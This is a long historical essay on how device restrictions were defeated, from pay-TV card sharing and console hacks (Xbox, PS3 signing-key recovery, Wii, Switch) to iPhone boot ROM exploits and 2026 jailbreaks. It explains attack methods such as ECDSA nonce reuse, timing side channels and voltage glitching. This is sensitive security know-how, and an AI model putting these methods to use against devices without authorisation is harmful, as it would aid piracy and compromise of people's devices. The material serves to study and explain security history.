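Set-top boxes eventually became cheap enough to replace along with the card. Anderson wrote that by 2020 a box cost only a few dollars, so operators often soldered the card's chip to the circuit board and replaced the whole box after a break.

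### EchoStar v. NDS

EchoStar blamed the posting of December 2000 on NDS, which supplied DirecTV's cards, and sued in 2003. A court order in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008) gives the background. After heavy piracy of its own cards in the late 1990s, NDS hired a well-known hacker, Christopher Tarnovsky, to fight piracy. Two other NDS employees reverse-engineered an EchoStar card and wrote a report on its weaknesses. An unknown person using an alias later published a method for hacking EchoStar's cards. EchoStar then replaced its cards at a cost of $94.6 million. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) put the number of cards replaced at more than nine million, which works out to about $10 each.

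After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting and had not taken part in a conspiracy. But it found that NDS had broken federal and Californian law in a separate test in 2000, when Tarnovsky used a piracy method to receive EchoStar's signal without authorisation. EchoStar had sought well over $1 billion, and the jury awarded $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages.

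Both sides claimed victory. On appeal, in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated the test as incidental, named NDS the prevailing party and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees. EchoStar eventually paid $18.9 million, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*.

The verdict does not support the claim that NDS sabotaged a competitor, but the case does show that NDS had the laboratory, the staff and a business reason to take that competitor's card apart. In a statement quoted in World Screen's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*, NDS blamed EchoStar's losses on Kudelski for spending too little on research and claimed a "current record of zero piracy" for itself.

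### Sharing a card that nobody has broken

Every receiver tuned to a channel needs the same control word at the same moment. In card sharing, a subscriber copies the control words as the card produces them and sends them over the internet to people who don't subscribe. Their receivers pick up the scrambled satellite broadcast and use the control words to descramble it. One subscription can then serve many households without anyone extracting the card's secrets.

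VideoCrypt viewers used an early form of control-word sharing that did not need a live connection. One subscriber recorded the control words during *Star Trek* and posted the file, and others who had videotaped the scrambled programme used it to decode their recordings later. Kuhn pointed out that replacing the cards would not stop this, because a sharer who pays for a subscription gets the new card too. Live sharing needed only 24 bits a second, because VideoCrypt's 60-bit control word changed every 2.5 seconds.

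Operators responded by protecting the link between the part that obtains the control word and the chip that descrambles the picture. Roelse, who worked for the conditional access supplier Irdeto, described a version in which each chip has its own private key. The chip receives an encrypted random number, not the control word itself, and calculates the control word from that number and the operator's public key. To decrypt the number, the chip needs another key, which it accepts only in a message that the operator has signed for that particular chip. A control word copied from one receiver is therefore useless to an unmodified chip in another.

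An attacker can still break open one chip and use it as a source of control words. The operator can try to trace that chip and stop authorising it. Each receiver that uses the stolen words also needs either its own modified chip or an unlicensed descrambler. Roelse's design also lets an operator recover after attackers have compromised everything except the chips, including the central authority's secrets. With earlier designs of this kind, the operator would have had to replace everyone's decoder.

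### From shared keys to shared pictures

By 2025–2026, pirates had largely turned to restreaming. A pirate subscribes, lets a genuine receiver decrypt the channel, captures the picture and sells it over the internet. Customers need neither a dish nor a descrambler, so binding control words to a chip has no effect on them. The pirate must send each customer several million bits a second, instead of the few dozen needed to share control words, but cheap broadband has made this affordable.

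Issuing new cards doesn't help either, because the pirate stream comes from an authorised receiver. Operators instead embed invisible marks in the picture to identify the subscription behind the stream, and ask courts to order internet providers to block the pirate servers. Acting quickly matters most for live sport, because a football match loses nearly all its value once it ends.

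## Running only approved software: game consoles from the first Xbox to the PlayStation 3

Pay-TV companies earn a monthly fee from each receiver, while console makers usually sell the console cheaply, sometimes at a loss, and make their money from the games. They lose that income if owners can run software that nobody paid the maker to approve.

Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, lists three uses that Microsoft wanted to prevent: playing copied games, running homebrew (software written without the maker's licence), and running Linux. Microsoft objected to Linux because someone who bought a subsidised Xbox as a cheap computer might never buy a game. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group that wanted to run Linux on the console.

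A console uses secure boot to start a trusted operating system, which checks the maker's signature on each game. An exact copy of a disc passes this check because it includes the signature, so the disc drive also checks for features of factory-made discs that an ordinary burner can't reproduce. Someone who only wants to play copied games need only bypass the drive's check, but running Linux or homebrew requires getting past the signature checks.

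### Xbox: a secret on an exposed wire

Microsoft developed the first Xbox quickly and released it in late 2001. It used ordinary PC parts, including an Intel processor with no room for Microsoft's own boot ROM, so Microsoft put the ROM in a neighbouring support chip. The 512-byte ROM included a 128-bit key, which the processor used to decrypt a bootloader stored in a rewritable memory chip.

Each time the console started, the ROM's contents travelled unencrypted to the processor over wires on the circuit board. According to a former employee cited by Steil, Microsoft's developers thought the connection was too fast for anyone to read.

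In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) explained how he read the Xbox's secret boot code as a doctoral student at MIT. He tapped the connection from the support chip, which had only ten signals, whereas the main memory had 128 data lines. He decided against opening the chip itself because that would have required an electron microscope. Commercial analysers for the connection cost more than $25,000, so he designed his own adapter board and attached it to a programmable chip from his thesis work. The project took three weeks of his spare time, and he put the cost at about $50 a board.

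Every Xbox contained the same 128-bit key. It was too long to guess, but the cipher used it for both encryption and decryption, so anyone who had it could prepare a bootloader that every Xbox would decrypt correctly. Huang suggested that the boot ROM should check a public-key signature instead, so that reading the ROM would not help anyone sign software, but he doubted that the code would fit into 512 bytes.

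The check on the decrypted bootloader was also ineffective, because it looked only at the last four bytes. With some ciphers, a change anywhere in a file garbles everything after it, so checking the end is enough. Microsoft had apparently planned to use such a cipher but switched to one that decrypts each byte independently, so a bootloader altered in the middle still passed. The evidence for the switch came from an old version of the boot code in the console's memory chip. Steil reports that Microsoft's build tools had put it there by accident, though Huang took it for a decoy.

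Sellers soon offered modchips, small circuits that an owner attaches to a console to replace or alter its start-up software. Early Xbox modchips needed 31 soldered wires. Later ones needed only nine because they used a connection that Microsoft had included for its own factory, and some required no soldering and took minutes to install. *Console Hacking 2010*, by members of the hacking group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), puts the Xbox's first break at four months after release.

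Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished support chips and made a new version with a different key and a check on the whole bootloader. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot code two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. The group used a feature that the processor still had for compatibility with 1980s PC software to make it start from ordinary memory instead of the boot ROM. The new check relied on a cipher that cryptographers already knew was unsuitable for this purpose, because certain pairs of changes to the bootloader left the result the same.

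Another flaw came from the switch from AMD to Intel processors. If the bootloader failed its check, the boot code deliberately caused an error that was supposed to halt the processor. The AMD processors in early development systems halted on this error, but the Intel processor in the finished console kept running and executed instructions from memory that an attacker could fill.

In July 2003 the Linux group released a method that needed no modchip. Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, and many mishandled saved games that contained overlong text. A doctored saved game could therefore take over the console through a game that Microsoft had signed. The group had this working in January and contacted Microsoft, which ignored them. The release included measures to hinder its use for copied games.

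The group extended the attack to the console's menu program, which had a similar bug, so that Linux could start without the game. Microsoft blacklisted the vulnerable version and then a second program with the same bug. It couldn't blacklist a third, because games already on sale ran that program every time they started.

### Xbox 360: copied games years before full control

Microsoft had IBM build a custom processor for the Xbox 360, released in November 2005. According to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, the boot ROM was inside the processor, so its contents no longer crossed the circuit board. The processor also encrypted program code before storing it in main memory, using keys that changed each time the console started.

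On the Xbox 360, a hypervisor, a small program with more authority than the operating system, controlled which parts of memory could hold runnable code. It allowed only code that Microsoft had signed, and never let a part of memory be both changeable and runnable. An attacker could run new code on the first Xbox by exploiting a badly written game, but on the Xbox 360 the attacker also had to get past the hypervisor.

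The processor contained 768 electronic fuses, each of which could change from zero to one but never back. Some stored a key unique to that console. Others recorded certain updates. After such an update, the console refused to start older system software, so its owner couldn't go back to a version with a known flaw. Steil and Domke (2007), in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, called the console's security system probably the most sophisticated of any console up to then.

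People could play copied games within six months of the Xbox 360's release. In May 2006 a hacker published altered firmware that made the disc drive report copied discs as originals. The hypervisor relied on the drive for this check, and the copies still carried Microsoft's signature, so the console ran them. To install the firmware, owners had to open the console and connect the drive to a PC. The method did not let them run homebrew software or Linux. Microsoft banned modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online service, and released new drive firmware, but several companies made the drives and protected them in different ways.

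The first break of the Xbox 360's hypervisor exploited a mistake that an update had introduced. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) dates the first flawed version to 31 October 2006. The discoverers were running their own code with full control by 16 November and demonstrated it publicly on 30 December. Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix six days later, seven weeks before the discoverers published the details.

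When a program asked the hypervisor for a service, it supplied a number identifying the service. The hypervisor checked only the lower half of the number but then used all of it, so a request could pass the check and still send the hypervisor to unprotected memory, where the attacker had placed false data. According to icode4.coffee, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, probably introduced the mistake while optimizing the hypervisor for speed. To gain full control this way, hackers also needed a doctored copy of the game *King Kong*, which would load only on a console with the altered drive firmware used to play copied games.

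The fuses were meant to stop updated consoles from returning to the flawed version. In August 2007 a hacker called arnezami, a name also used to publish the AACS processing key that February, found a way round them. The console compared a secret code one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so the delay revealed how many bytes were correct. For a 16-byte code, an attacker would need at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Microsoft changed the comparison in early 2008. In November 2009 hackers published a more convenient way to load the flawed hypervisor, but an update that August had already blocked it.

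In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli published the Reset Glitch Hack, a form of fault injection. It sent a very short pulse on the reset line while the processor was checking the next stage of the start-up software, which could make the check succeed when it should have failed. Many attempts did not work, so the console kept restarting until one did.

Microsoft couldn't remove this flaw from existing processors. Its updates and hardware revisions made the attack harder, and a later circuit board protected the reset line. People had gained full control of up-to-date consoles more than five years after they first ran copied games, and they had to install extra hardware inside each console to do it.

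The Xbox 360's hypervisor held up much better than the hardware around it. Before finding a second flaw in it, icode4.coffee knew of only one from nearly 20 years, the 2006 flaw. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes how icode4.coffee's search turned to short programs, signed by Microsoft, that the hypervisor runs on request.

### Wii: a comparison that stopped too early

Nintendo released the Wii in 2006, and bushing and colleagues date its first break to one month after release. Modchips for the disc drive let owners play copied games in 2007. Homebrew followed in 2008, when hackers used a doctored saved game to take control of the console.

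The Wii also had a mistake in its signature check. A console checks a signature by recovering a fingerprint from it and comparing that with the software's fingerprint. Nintendo's programmers used a comparison routine meant for text, which treats a zero byte as the end. If both fingerprints began with a zero byte, the routine stopped there and reported a match. An attacker would need about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts to match a full 20-byte fingerprint, but only about 256 to produce one that begins with a zero byte.

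The signature mathematics was sound, but the code that used it had an error. Microsoft had made similar mistakes with the first Xbox, which checked only four bytes of its bootloader, and the Xbox 360, which checked only half of a number.

A maker can fix a mistake like this in software it can update, but not in start-up code that a console accepts only in its original form. Bushing and colleagues counted 30 million vulnerable bootloaders among 73 million Wiis, which suggests that Nintendo fixed the code partway through production. They also counted a million users of the Homebrew Channel, a menu for unapproved programs, or about one console in 73. That count leaves out people who only played copied games.

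### PlayStation 3: a hypervisor that did not check the games

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with an option called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. A hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, including 3D graphics. In 2009 Sony left the option out of a slimmer model. The following year, George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, gained access to the hypervisor from Linux on an older model by electrically disturbing the console's memory. Sony then removed OtherOS from the older consoles too, through an update.

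Later in 2010, sellers began offering PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that gave users control of the console's operating system. It imitated several USB devices and sent the console inconsistent descriptions of them, which corrupted the console's memory. Owners could then play copied games, even though the dongle did not defeat the hypervisor or the isolated processor that handled Sony's keys. Bushing and colleagues explain that Sony's hypervisor, unlike Microsoft's, played no part in ensuring that only approved code ran. Once the dongle had altered the operating system, the console would load games from its hard disk. The altered system could also use the isolated processor to decrypt any protected program.

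Sony fixed the flaw that the dongle exploited, but owners used a leaked Sony service program to go back to the older software. Hackers also used the operating-system flaw to restore Linux, this time with access to 3D graphics, and to run it on the slim model, which had never offered Linux.

At the CCC congress in December 2010, bushing and colleagues presented two further failures. The programs that loaded each stage of the PS3's software used a list of revoked software to block programs that were no longer trusted, but copied the list into protected memory without checking its length. An overlong list could overwrite the loader and expose its decryption keys.

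Decryption keys let the group read Sony's software but not sign software of its own. Signing required Sony's private keys, which are never stored in a console. The group calculated them from signatures that Sony had already published.

### How one repeated number reveals a signing key

Sony used the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a standard method. The signer has a private key, *k*, and computes a fingerprint of the software, *e*. For each signature, the signer also picks a fresh random number, *m*. A calculation that nobody can practically reverse turns *m* into another number, *R*. The signer then computes

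*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

and publishes *R* and *S* as the signature. Anyone can work out *e* from the software, so the only unknowns are *k* and *m*. One equation is not enough to find two unknowns. A second signature provides another equation, but its new value of *m* adds another unknown.

If the signer uses the same *m* twice, the two signatures give two equations with still only two unknowns. The mistake is easy to spot because *R* is also the same in both signatures.

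Suppose that *k* = 7, *m* = 3 and *R* = 10, and that two programs have the fingerprints 5 and 11. The signer computes

- *S*₁ = (5 + 7 × 10) / 3 = 25
- *S*₂ = (11 + 7 × 10) / 3 = 27

An observer knows the fingerprints, *R* and both values of *S*. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the part that contains *k*:

*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / *m*

So *m* = (11 − 5) / (27 − 25) = 3. Putting this into the first equation gives the private key:

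*k* = (*mS*₁ − *e*₁) / *R* = (3 × 25 − 5) / 10 = 7

Real ECDSA keeps only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime and has a special rule for division, but the same steps work. With 19 as the prime, the signer would publish 6 and 8 instead of 25 and 27, and the observer would still find *m* = 3 and *k* = 7.

Accounts differ slightly on whether Sony used the same number for every signature, as a comment on Slashdot (2010) said, or a fixed number for each signing key, as in a description quoted in a discussion started by Grieu (2011). Either way, two signatures made with the same key are enough to reveal that key. Sony could have avoided the mistake with very little work. Bushing and colleagues showed the short program they used to sign updates to their Homebrew Channel, and it draws a new random number for each signature.

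Within days of the talk, Hotz published the PS3's root key, and Sony later sued him. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that anyone could use the key to sign code as Sony. Until then, people had needed a dongle to play copied games, according to Techgage's *PlayStation 3's Code Signing Cracked*. Sony could still change its later software, but it could not update the loaders at the base of the start-up sequence in consoles it had already sold.

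### The four consoles compared

The first breaks of the Xbox and Wii are dated here by bushing and colleagues' count.

| Console | Release | First public break | Easy use of copied games | Unapproved software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Late 2001 | After 4 months | 2002, modchips | 2002, modchips; 2003, saved games |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | May 2006, drive firmware | May 2006, drive firmware | December 2006, demonstration; August 2011, Reset Glitch Hack |
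| Wii | 2006 | After 1 month | 2007, drive modchips | 2008, saved games |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010, Hotz's attack | 2010, USB dongle | 2010, USB dongle; 2011, published root key |

How long a restriction is said to have lasted depends heavily on when the count starts and stops. Bushing and colleagues give the Xbox 360 twelve months because they count from release to the hypervisor break and leave out the drive firmware. They give the PlayStation 3 four years, or twelve months if the count starts when Sony closed it to Linux. The choice between those two figures matters for theories about hackers' motives.

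Microsoft's changes from one console to the next are the easiest to trace. After Huang read the first Xbox's key from exposed wires, Microsoft moved the boot code into the processor and encrypted code in memory for the Xbox 360. After the Reset Glitch Hack, it designed the Xbox One so that reset glitching was not possible. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* reports that an attacker broke into the console more than a decade after its release by disturbing the processor's voltage instead.

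Sony did not bring the Linux option back on the PlayStation 4. Nintendo could not correct the flawed boot code in millions of Wiis, and it later sold millions of Switch consoles with another flaw in boot code that it could not update.

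## Boot code that cannot be repaired: the iPhone and the Nintendo Switch

Apple and Nvidia have both sold chips with errors in the boot ROM, and neither could correct the chips already in customers' hands. Manufacturers could fix such errors if the boot ROM accepted updates after sale, but that would make it less secure. Kotaku Australia quoted Kate Temkin, the security researcher who published the Switch's boot flaw in 2018, explaining that anyone with a powerful enough exploit (a working way of using a flaw) could then install their own patches and get past every later check.

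The drawback of that protection is that owners may have to replace a flawed device, according to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices.

Designers keep boot ROMs short for this reason, but they usually include a recovery mode, which accepts replacement software over a USB cable when the software on the device is damaged. Recovery mode was the weak point of both the iPhone and the Switch. The three flaws that matter most here were all in how the chips handled the USB connection: checkm8 and usbliter8 on the iPhone, and Fusée Gelée on the Switch.

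### The first iPhones

When Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, it ran only Apple's own applications and, in the United States, worked only on AT&T's network. Hackers had bypassed both restrictions by the end of August. George Hotz, who later attacked the PlayStation 3, unlocked his phone from AT&T's network by opening it and soldering.

One early jailbreak used a flaw in how the phone opened one type of image file. *Apple Set to Disable iPhone Apps — Again* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007) reported that the iPhones about to go on sale in Britain that November already had an update that fixed the flaw. Apple could fix flaws in ordinary software within weeks, although owners who wanted other companies' apps could put off installing the update.

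Apple could fix a boot ROM flaw only in phones it had not yet made. In October 2009 it began shipping iPhone 3GS units without a boot ROM flaw that jailbreakers had relied on. According to *Apple Modifies Boot ROM on Revised iPhone 3GS Models to Hinder Jailbreaking* (2009), this was apparently the first time Apple had quietly changed the boot ROM of a phone in production. A year later Hotz published another boot ROM flaw, which worked on the iPhone 4.

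Jailbreaking was fast and free in 2010. *Apple iOS Jailbreak Follows Security Update* (Prince, 2010) described a tool that a group called the iPhone Dev-Team released hours after Apple updated iOS, the iPhone's operating system. On newer devices the jailbreak was "tethered", meaning the owner had to connect the phone to a computer at every restart.

### Checkm8

Almost nine years passed before anyone published a boot ROM flaw for an iPhone newer than the iPhone 4. On 27 September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX released checkm8, which worked on every Apple chip from the A5 to the A11. According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019), it affected hundreds of millions of devices, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X.

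CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, classified the error as a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old data. An attacker may have put something else there in the meantime. The vulnerable iPhone 8 was still on sale when Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) reported that Apple had already removed the flaw from its two newest generations of chips, the A12 and A13.

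An attacker using Checkm8 needed the phone in hand, and the effect ended when the phone restarted, according to an interview with axi0mX quoted in Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*. The exploit changed only what the phone was running at that moment, not the boot ROM.

Checkm8 also did not reveal the owner's passcode. Since the iPhone 5s of 2013, Apple's phone chips have included the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor with its own boot ROM. The Enclave combines the passcode with a secret number unique to the phone to produce the keys to the owner's data. Someone who controls the main processor still has to guess the passcode, and has to do it on that phone.

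Apple designed each passcode guess to take about 80 milliseconds. Even if an attacker bypassed the enforced delays after wrong guesses, trying all one million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. Trying every six-character code made of lower-case letters and digits (36⁶, or about 2.2 billion) would take five and a half years. Trail of Bits therefore recommended a passcode that includes letters.

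The Secure Enclave thus protected owners against thieves and police, but it did little to stop owners from jailbreaking their own phones, since they knew the passcode.

### Usbliter8

In 2019 Trail of Bits advised people to buy a phone with an A12 or later chip. No one published a boot flaw for those chips for almost seven years, until the security company Paradigm Shift released usbliter8 on 18 June 2026. It works on the A12 and A13. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the flaw to a USB controller that Apple licensed from Synopsys. Under certain conditions the controller writes data outside the memory set aside for it.

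The older A11 was not affected because its software reset the controller's position in memory after every message. In the A14 and later chips, Apple appears to have restricted where the controller can write. The A12 and A13 had neither protection, and Paradigm Shift advised owners of devices with those chips to move to newer hardware.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reported that usbliter8 does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave but could open new ways to attack it. By August, usbliter8 had been enough to run a jailbroken version of the new iOS 27 on a 2019 phone, the iPhone 11 Pro, according to Cyber Security News.

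### The Switch and its supplier's mistake

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017. Its main processor, the Tegra X1, came from Nvidia, which had already used the chip in its own SHIELD TV (Lu 2022, *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*). The chip's recovery mode was supposed to accept only messages signed with the device manufacturer's key.

The error was a missing bounds check. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for an incoming message but copies in 150. The last 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction to run after the copy. A bounds check compares the length of the data with the space available and rejects anything too long. SecurityWeek explained that an attacker could control the length of a copy in Nvidia's boot ROM. The overflow happened before the signature check, so the attacker did not need a signature.

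Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that exploiting the flaw compromised the chip's entire root of trust, whatever software the device ran. An attacker could also read secrets stored permanently in the chip. The flaw affected many Tegra devices besides the Switch, according to a statement by Temkin quoted in Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* (2018).

According to TechCrunch, the hacking group fail0verflow had found the flaw independently and was the first to mention it publicly, in January 2018. Temkin's group, ReSwitched, warned Nvidia, Nintendo and Google before publishing. Palumbo's *Nintendo Switch Hack Released Alongside Linux Port* reports that ReSwitched had to publish early, on 23 April, because somebody leaked the flaw that day. Such warnings usually give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but no update could fix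 this one.

Nvidia could still make small corrections to the boot ROM at the factory, and from mid-2018 Nintendo sold Switches without the flaw. A revised processor followed in 2019. In 2020 Team Xecuter, a group that American prosecutors charged later that year, began selling modchips for the corrected consoles. The modchips used fault injection, and installing one required opening the console and soldering. Hobbyists later published a version that ran on a general-purpose chip costing a few dollars.

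Nintendo's correction therefore meant that later Switches had to be modified one at a time, whereas a single flaw had exposed all the early ones. Owners of the first Switches needed little more than a cable to exploit that flaw. Later consoles needed a modchip, and although cheap parts reduced its price, fitting it took as much labour as before.

The time to break varied widely, even among chips with the same flaw:

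| Chip | First sold | Boot flaw published | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A4 | April 2010 | October 2010 | 6 months |
| Apple A5 | March 2011 | September 2019 | 8½ years |
| Apple A11 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2 years |
| Apple A12 | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7¾ years |
| Apple A13 | September 2019 | June 2026 | 6¾ years |
| Nvidia Tegra X1 | 2015 | April 2018 | About 3 years; under 14 months from the Switch's release |

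The A5 and A11 had the same error, so their restrictions lasted for different lengths of time only because Apple released the chips at different times. If a company copies an undiscovered flaw from one generation to the next, its discovery can expose the newest products on the same day as the oldest.

### Fewer jailbreaks for ordinary owners

Most jailbreaks use flaws in iOS rather than the boot ROM, and Apple has made the iOS flaws much harder to exploit. iVerify, a phone-security company, lists a new layer of protection for almost every year. In 2021, for example, Apple prevented parts of the memory used by the kernel, the core of the operating system, from being changed once written. Critics of the early layers said Apple mainly wanted to protect its App Store income. In iVerify's view, the protections added since 2018 have also significantly hindered attackers.

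Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in 2025. It is designed to stop memory errors like those behind checkm8 and the Switch exploit. The processor tags each piece of memory, and a program needs the matching tag to use it. A program that writes past the end of its own memory, or tries to use memory it has already released, will usually have the wrong tag, and the processor stops it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says the work took half a decade.

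Elcomsoft sells tools for extracting data from phones, so it has a commercial reason to get past such protections. Its *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* acknowledged that the company's extraction software worked on earlier chips but failed on those with the new feature.

Free tools now cover fewer phones. Sophos (2021) reported that in February 2021 the unc0ver jailbreak supported every iPhone model on any version up to iOS 14.3. In October 2026, a guide by iClarified, an Apple news site, recommended a tool called Dopamine for iPhones with chips up to the A17, released in 2023, and only on certain versions of iOS. Owners also have less reason to jailbreak their phones. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that people used to do so for features such as video recording, which Apple later provided itself.

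Rising prices suggest that exploits have become harder to find. The broker Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for a remote jailbreak of iOS 9 in 2015, and up to $2 million in 2019 for one that needed no action by the phone's owner. But prices also depend on supply and demand. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iOS exploit for a few months because hackers had submitted so many.

### A jailbreak on launch day

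On 16 October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. The jailbreak survived a restart without the help of a computer. WinFuture reported that no jailbreak of current Apple hardware had done this since iOS 9. iTnews reported that the researchers had bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement (*Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*).

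Calif had used AI models, including some of Anthropic's, to look for errors in Apple's software. In May, according to WinFuture, Calif took five days with Anthropic's Mythos Preview to write an attack on the Mac version of the same protections. Apple's layers work by making attacks take more work, as Calif observed that month, and AI may now be reducing some of that work.

A week after the Paris demonstration, Calif jailbroke Apple's iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. The phone's restrictions lasted less than a day if measured to the first public break, but its owners gained nothing from the jailbreak. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reported that Calif would not release a tool for users and that iOS 27.2 would fix the flaws.

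In November Calif showed a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for people at high risk of attack. The jailbreak appeared to remain after the phone updated to iOS 27.2, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026). The update may still have fixed the flaws, because a phone that an attacker already controls may stay compromised even if the same attack would fail on a freshly updated one. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) noted that by 8 November Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded.

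### Exploits that nobody publishes

CNAS offers the iPhone as evidence that checks built into a chip can keep out unauthorised software. For ordinary owners of recent models, that is largely true. But the shortage of public jailbreaks doesn't show that nobody can break the phone, because people who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret. Apple fixes the flaw once it is published, and a government or forensic company will pay for it only while it works.

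There is plenty of evidence of private breaks. Apple writes that the only attacks it sees on the iPhone's underlying system come from mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments, and that these attacks cost millions of dollars and target very few people. iClarified's *Apple Sends Spyware Threat Alerts to Users in 110 Countries* (2026) describes warnings that Apple sent that August. MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reports that the next month Apple fixed another flaw that it believed someone had used against a small number of people. The attackers broke into other people's phones, but an owner also needs control over the whole system to jailbreak a phone.

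Forensic companies may have known about the boot flaws before the public did. According to IntoMobile (2026), Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which sell phone-cracking systems to police, almost certainly already had techniques similar to usbliter8. If so, the dates in the table are too late, and nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

Rohlf objects to the iPhone comparison on the grounds that a state would invest far more than a jailbreaker. His objection fits this record. Apple's protections have made an attack cost more than most owners would pay, but a government could still afford one.

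Private exploits can also become public without their sellers' consent. Coruna, a commercial spyware kit for iOS 17, leaked in full after Google caught it in use, according to Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*. iVerify now lists Coruna among the tools people use to customise their own phones.

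## Consoles designed against physical attack: Xbox One, PlayStation 5 and Switch 2

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) notes that hackers had by then used fault injection against both the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. Microsoft therefore designed the Xbox One to withstand owners who attacked the hardware as well as the software. Its engineers called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to the technology site TechSpot. Nobody publicly took control of its boot ROM until years after Microsoft had stopped making the console. This is among the strongest evidence from consumer devices that a restriction can outlast a product's time on sale.

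### Trusting one chip

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and explained the design at two conferences in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on one of the talks, describes a threat model in which the owner is the attacker. The console's main chip had features only 28 nanometres across, so altering a finished chip would cost more than it was worth. Microsoft decided to trust only that chip.

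An owner could replace any other part with a device that imitated it, or read and change the signals on any pin. The chip therefore could not trust anything it read from flash memory, the hard disk or even main memory.

Microsoft also aimed to make modifying a console cost its owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600. At that price, most people who wanted free games would do better to buy a few. The target did not cover attackers willing to spend thousands of dollars on the equipment that chip makers use to examine their own products.

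A separate security processor inside the main chip controlled the start-up sequence. It recorded a fingerprint of each stage and, like the Xbox 360, used fuses to block older software. Each key was available only during the stage that needed it. Only the boot ROM could use the key that all consoles shared, so a hacker who later took over the operating system would not find it. When someone played a game, the chip decrypted it and re-encrypted it under a different key before putting it in main memory.

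Keys also changed with each software version. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, calls this a "morphing key tree". A hacker who broke one version of the operating system or hypervisor could not use that break to decrypt later updates or games. Microsoft could therefore recover from a flaw in any layer except the boot ROM, which held only about 19 kilobytes of code.

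Pluton, a security processor for Windows PCs, came directly from Chen's work on the console, according to Microsoft's company biography *Tony Chen*.

### Partial breaks in 2024

Hackers did find flaws in the outer layers. The Xbox One ran apps and games in separate virtual machines, software imitations of a computer that isolate the programs inside them. In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave owners full control of the virtual machine for apps. De Meo explained in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that this was not a jailbreak and did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and blacklisted the app the exploit relied on.

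The same month, a group of hobbyists used a flaw in the game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to copy other games off the console in decrypted form. A system update blocked their method, but they published another that worked on the updated system (Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024)).

Brandt later said in a forum discussion that crtasm started, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that Collateral Damage was not really a proper hack because it had not reached the system that controls the virtual machines. But one decrypted copy is enough to preserve a game or run it on another machine. By that measure, the Xbox One's protection lasted about ten years and eight months.

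### Bliss

At the RE//verse conference in early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM. Microsoft had written that code from scratch, and Gaasedelen had found no programming error in it, so he had to make the code run incorrectly.

Bliss disturbs the chip's voltage twice during one start-up. The first fault makes the security processor skip the code that switches on memory protection. The second makes it run data the attacker supplied, as Schneier on Security explains. The attacker then has control before the console has checked any signatures, and can decrypt or alter every later stage of start-up.

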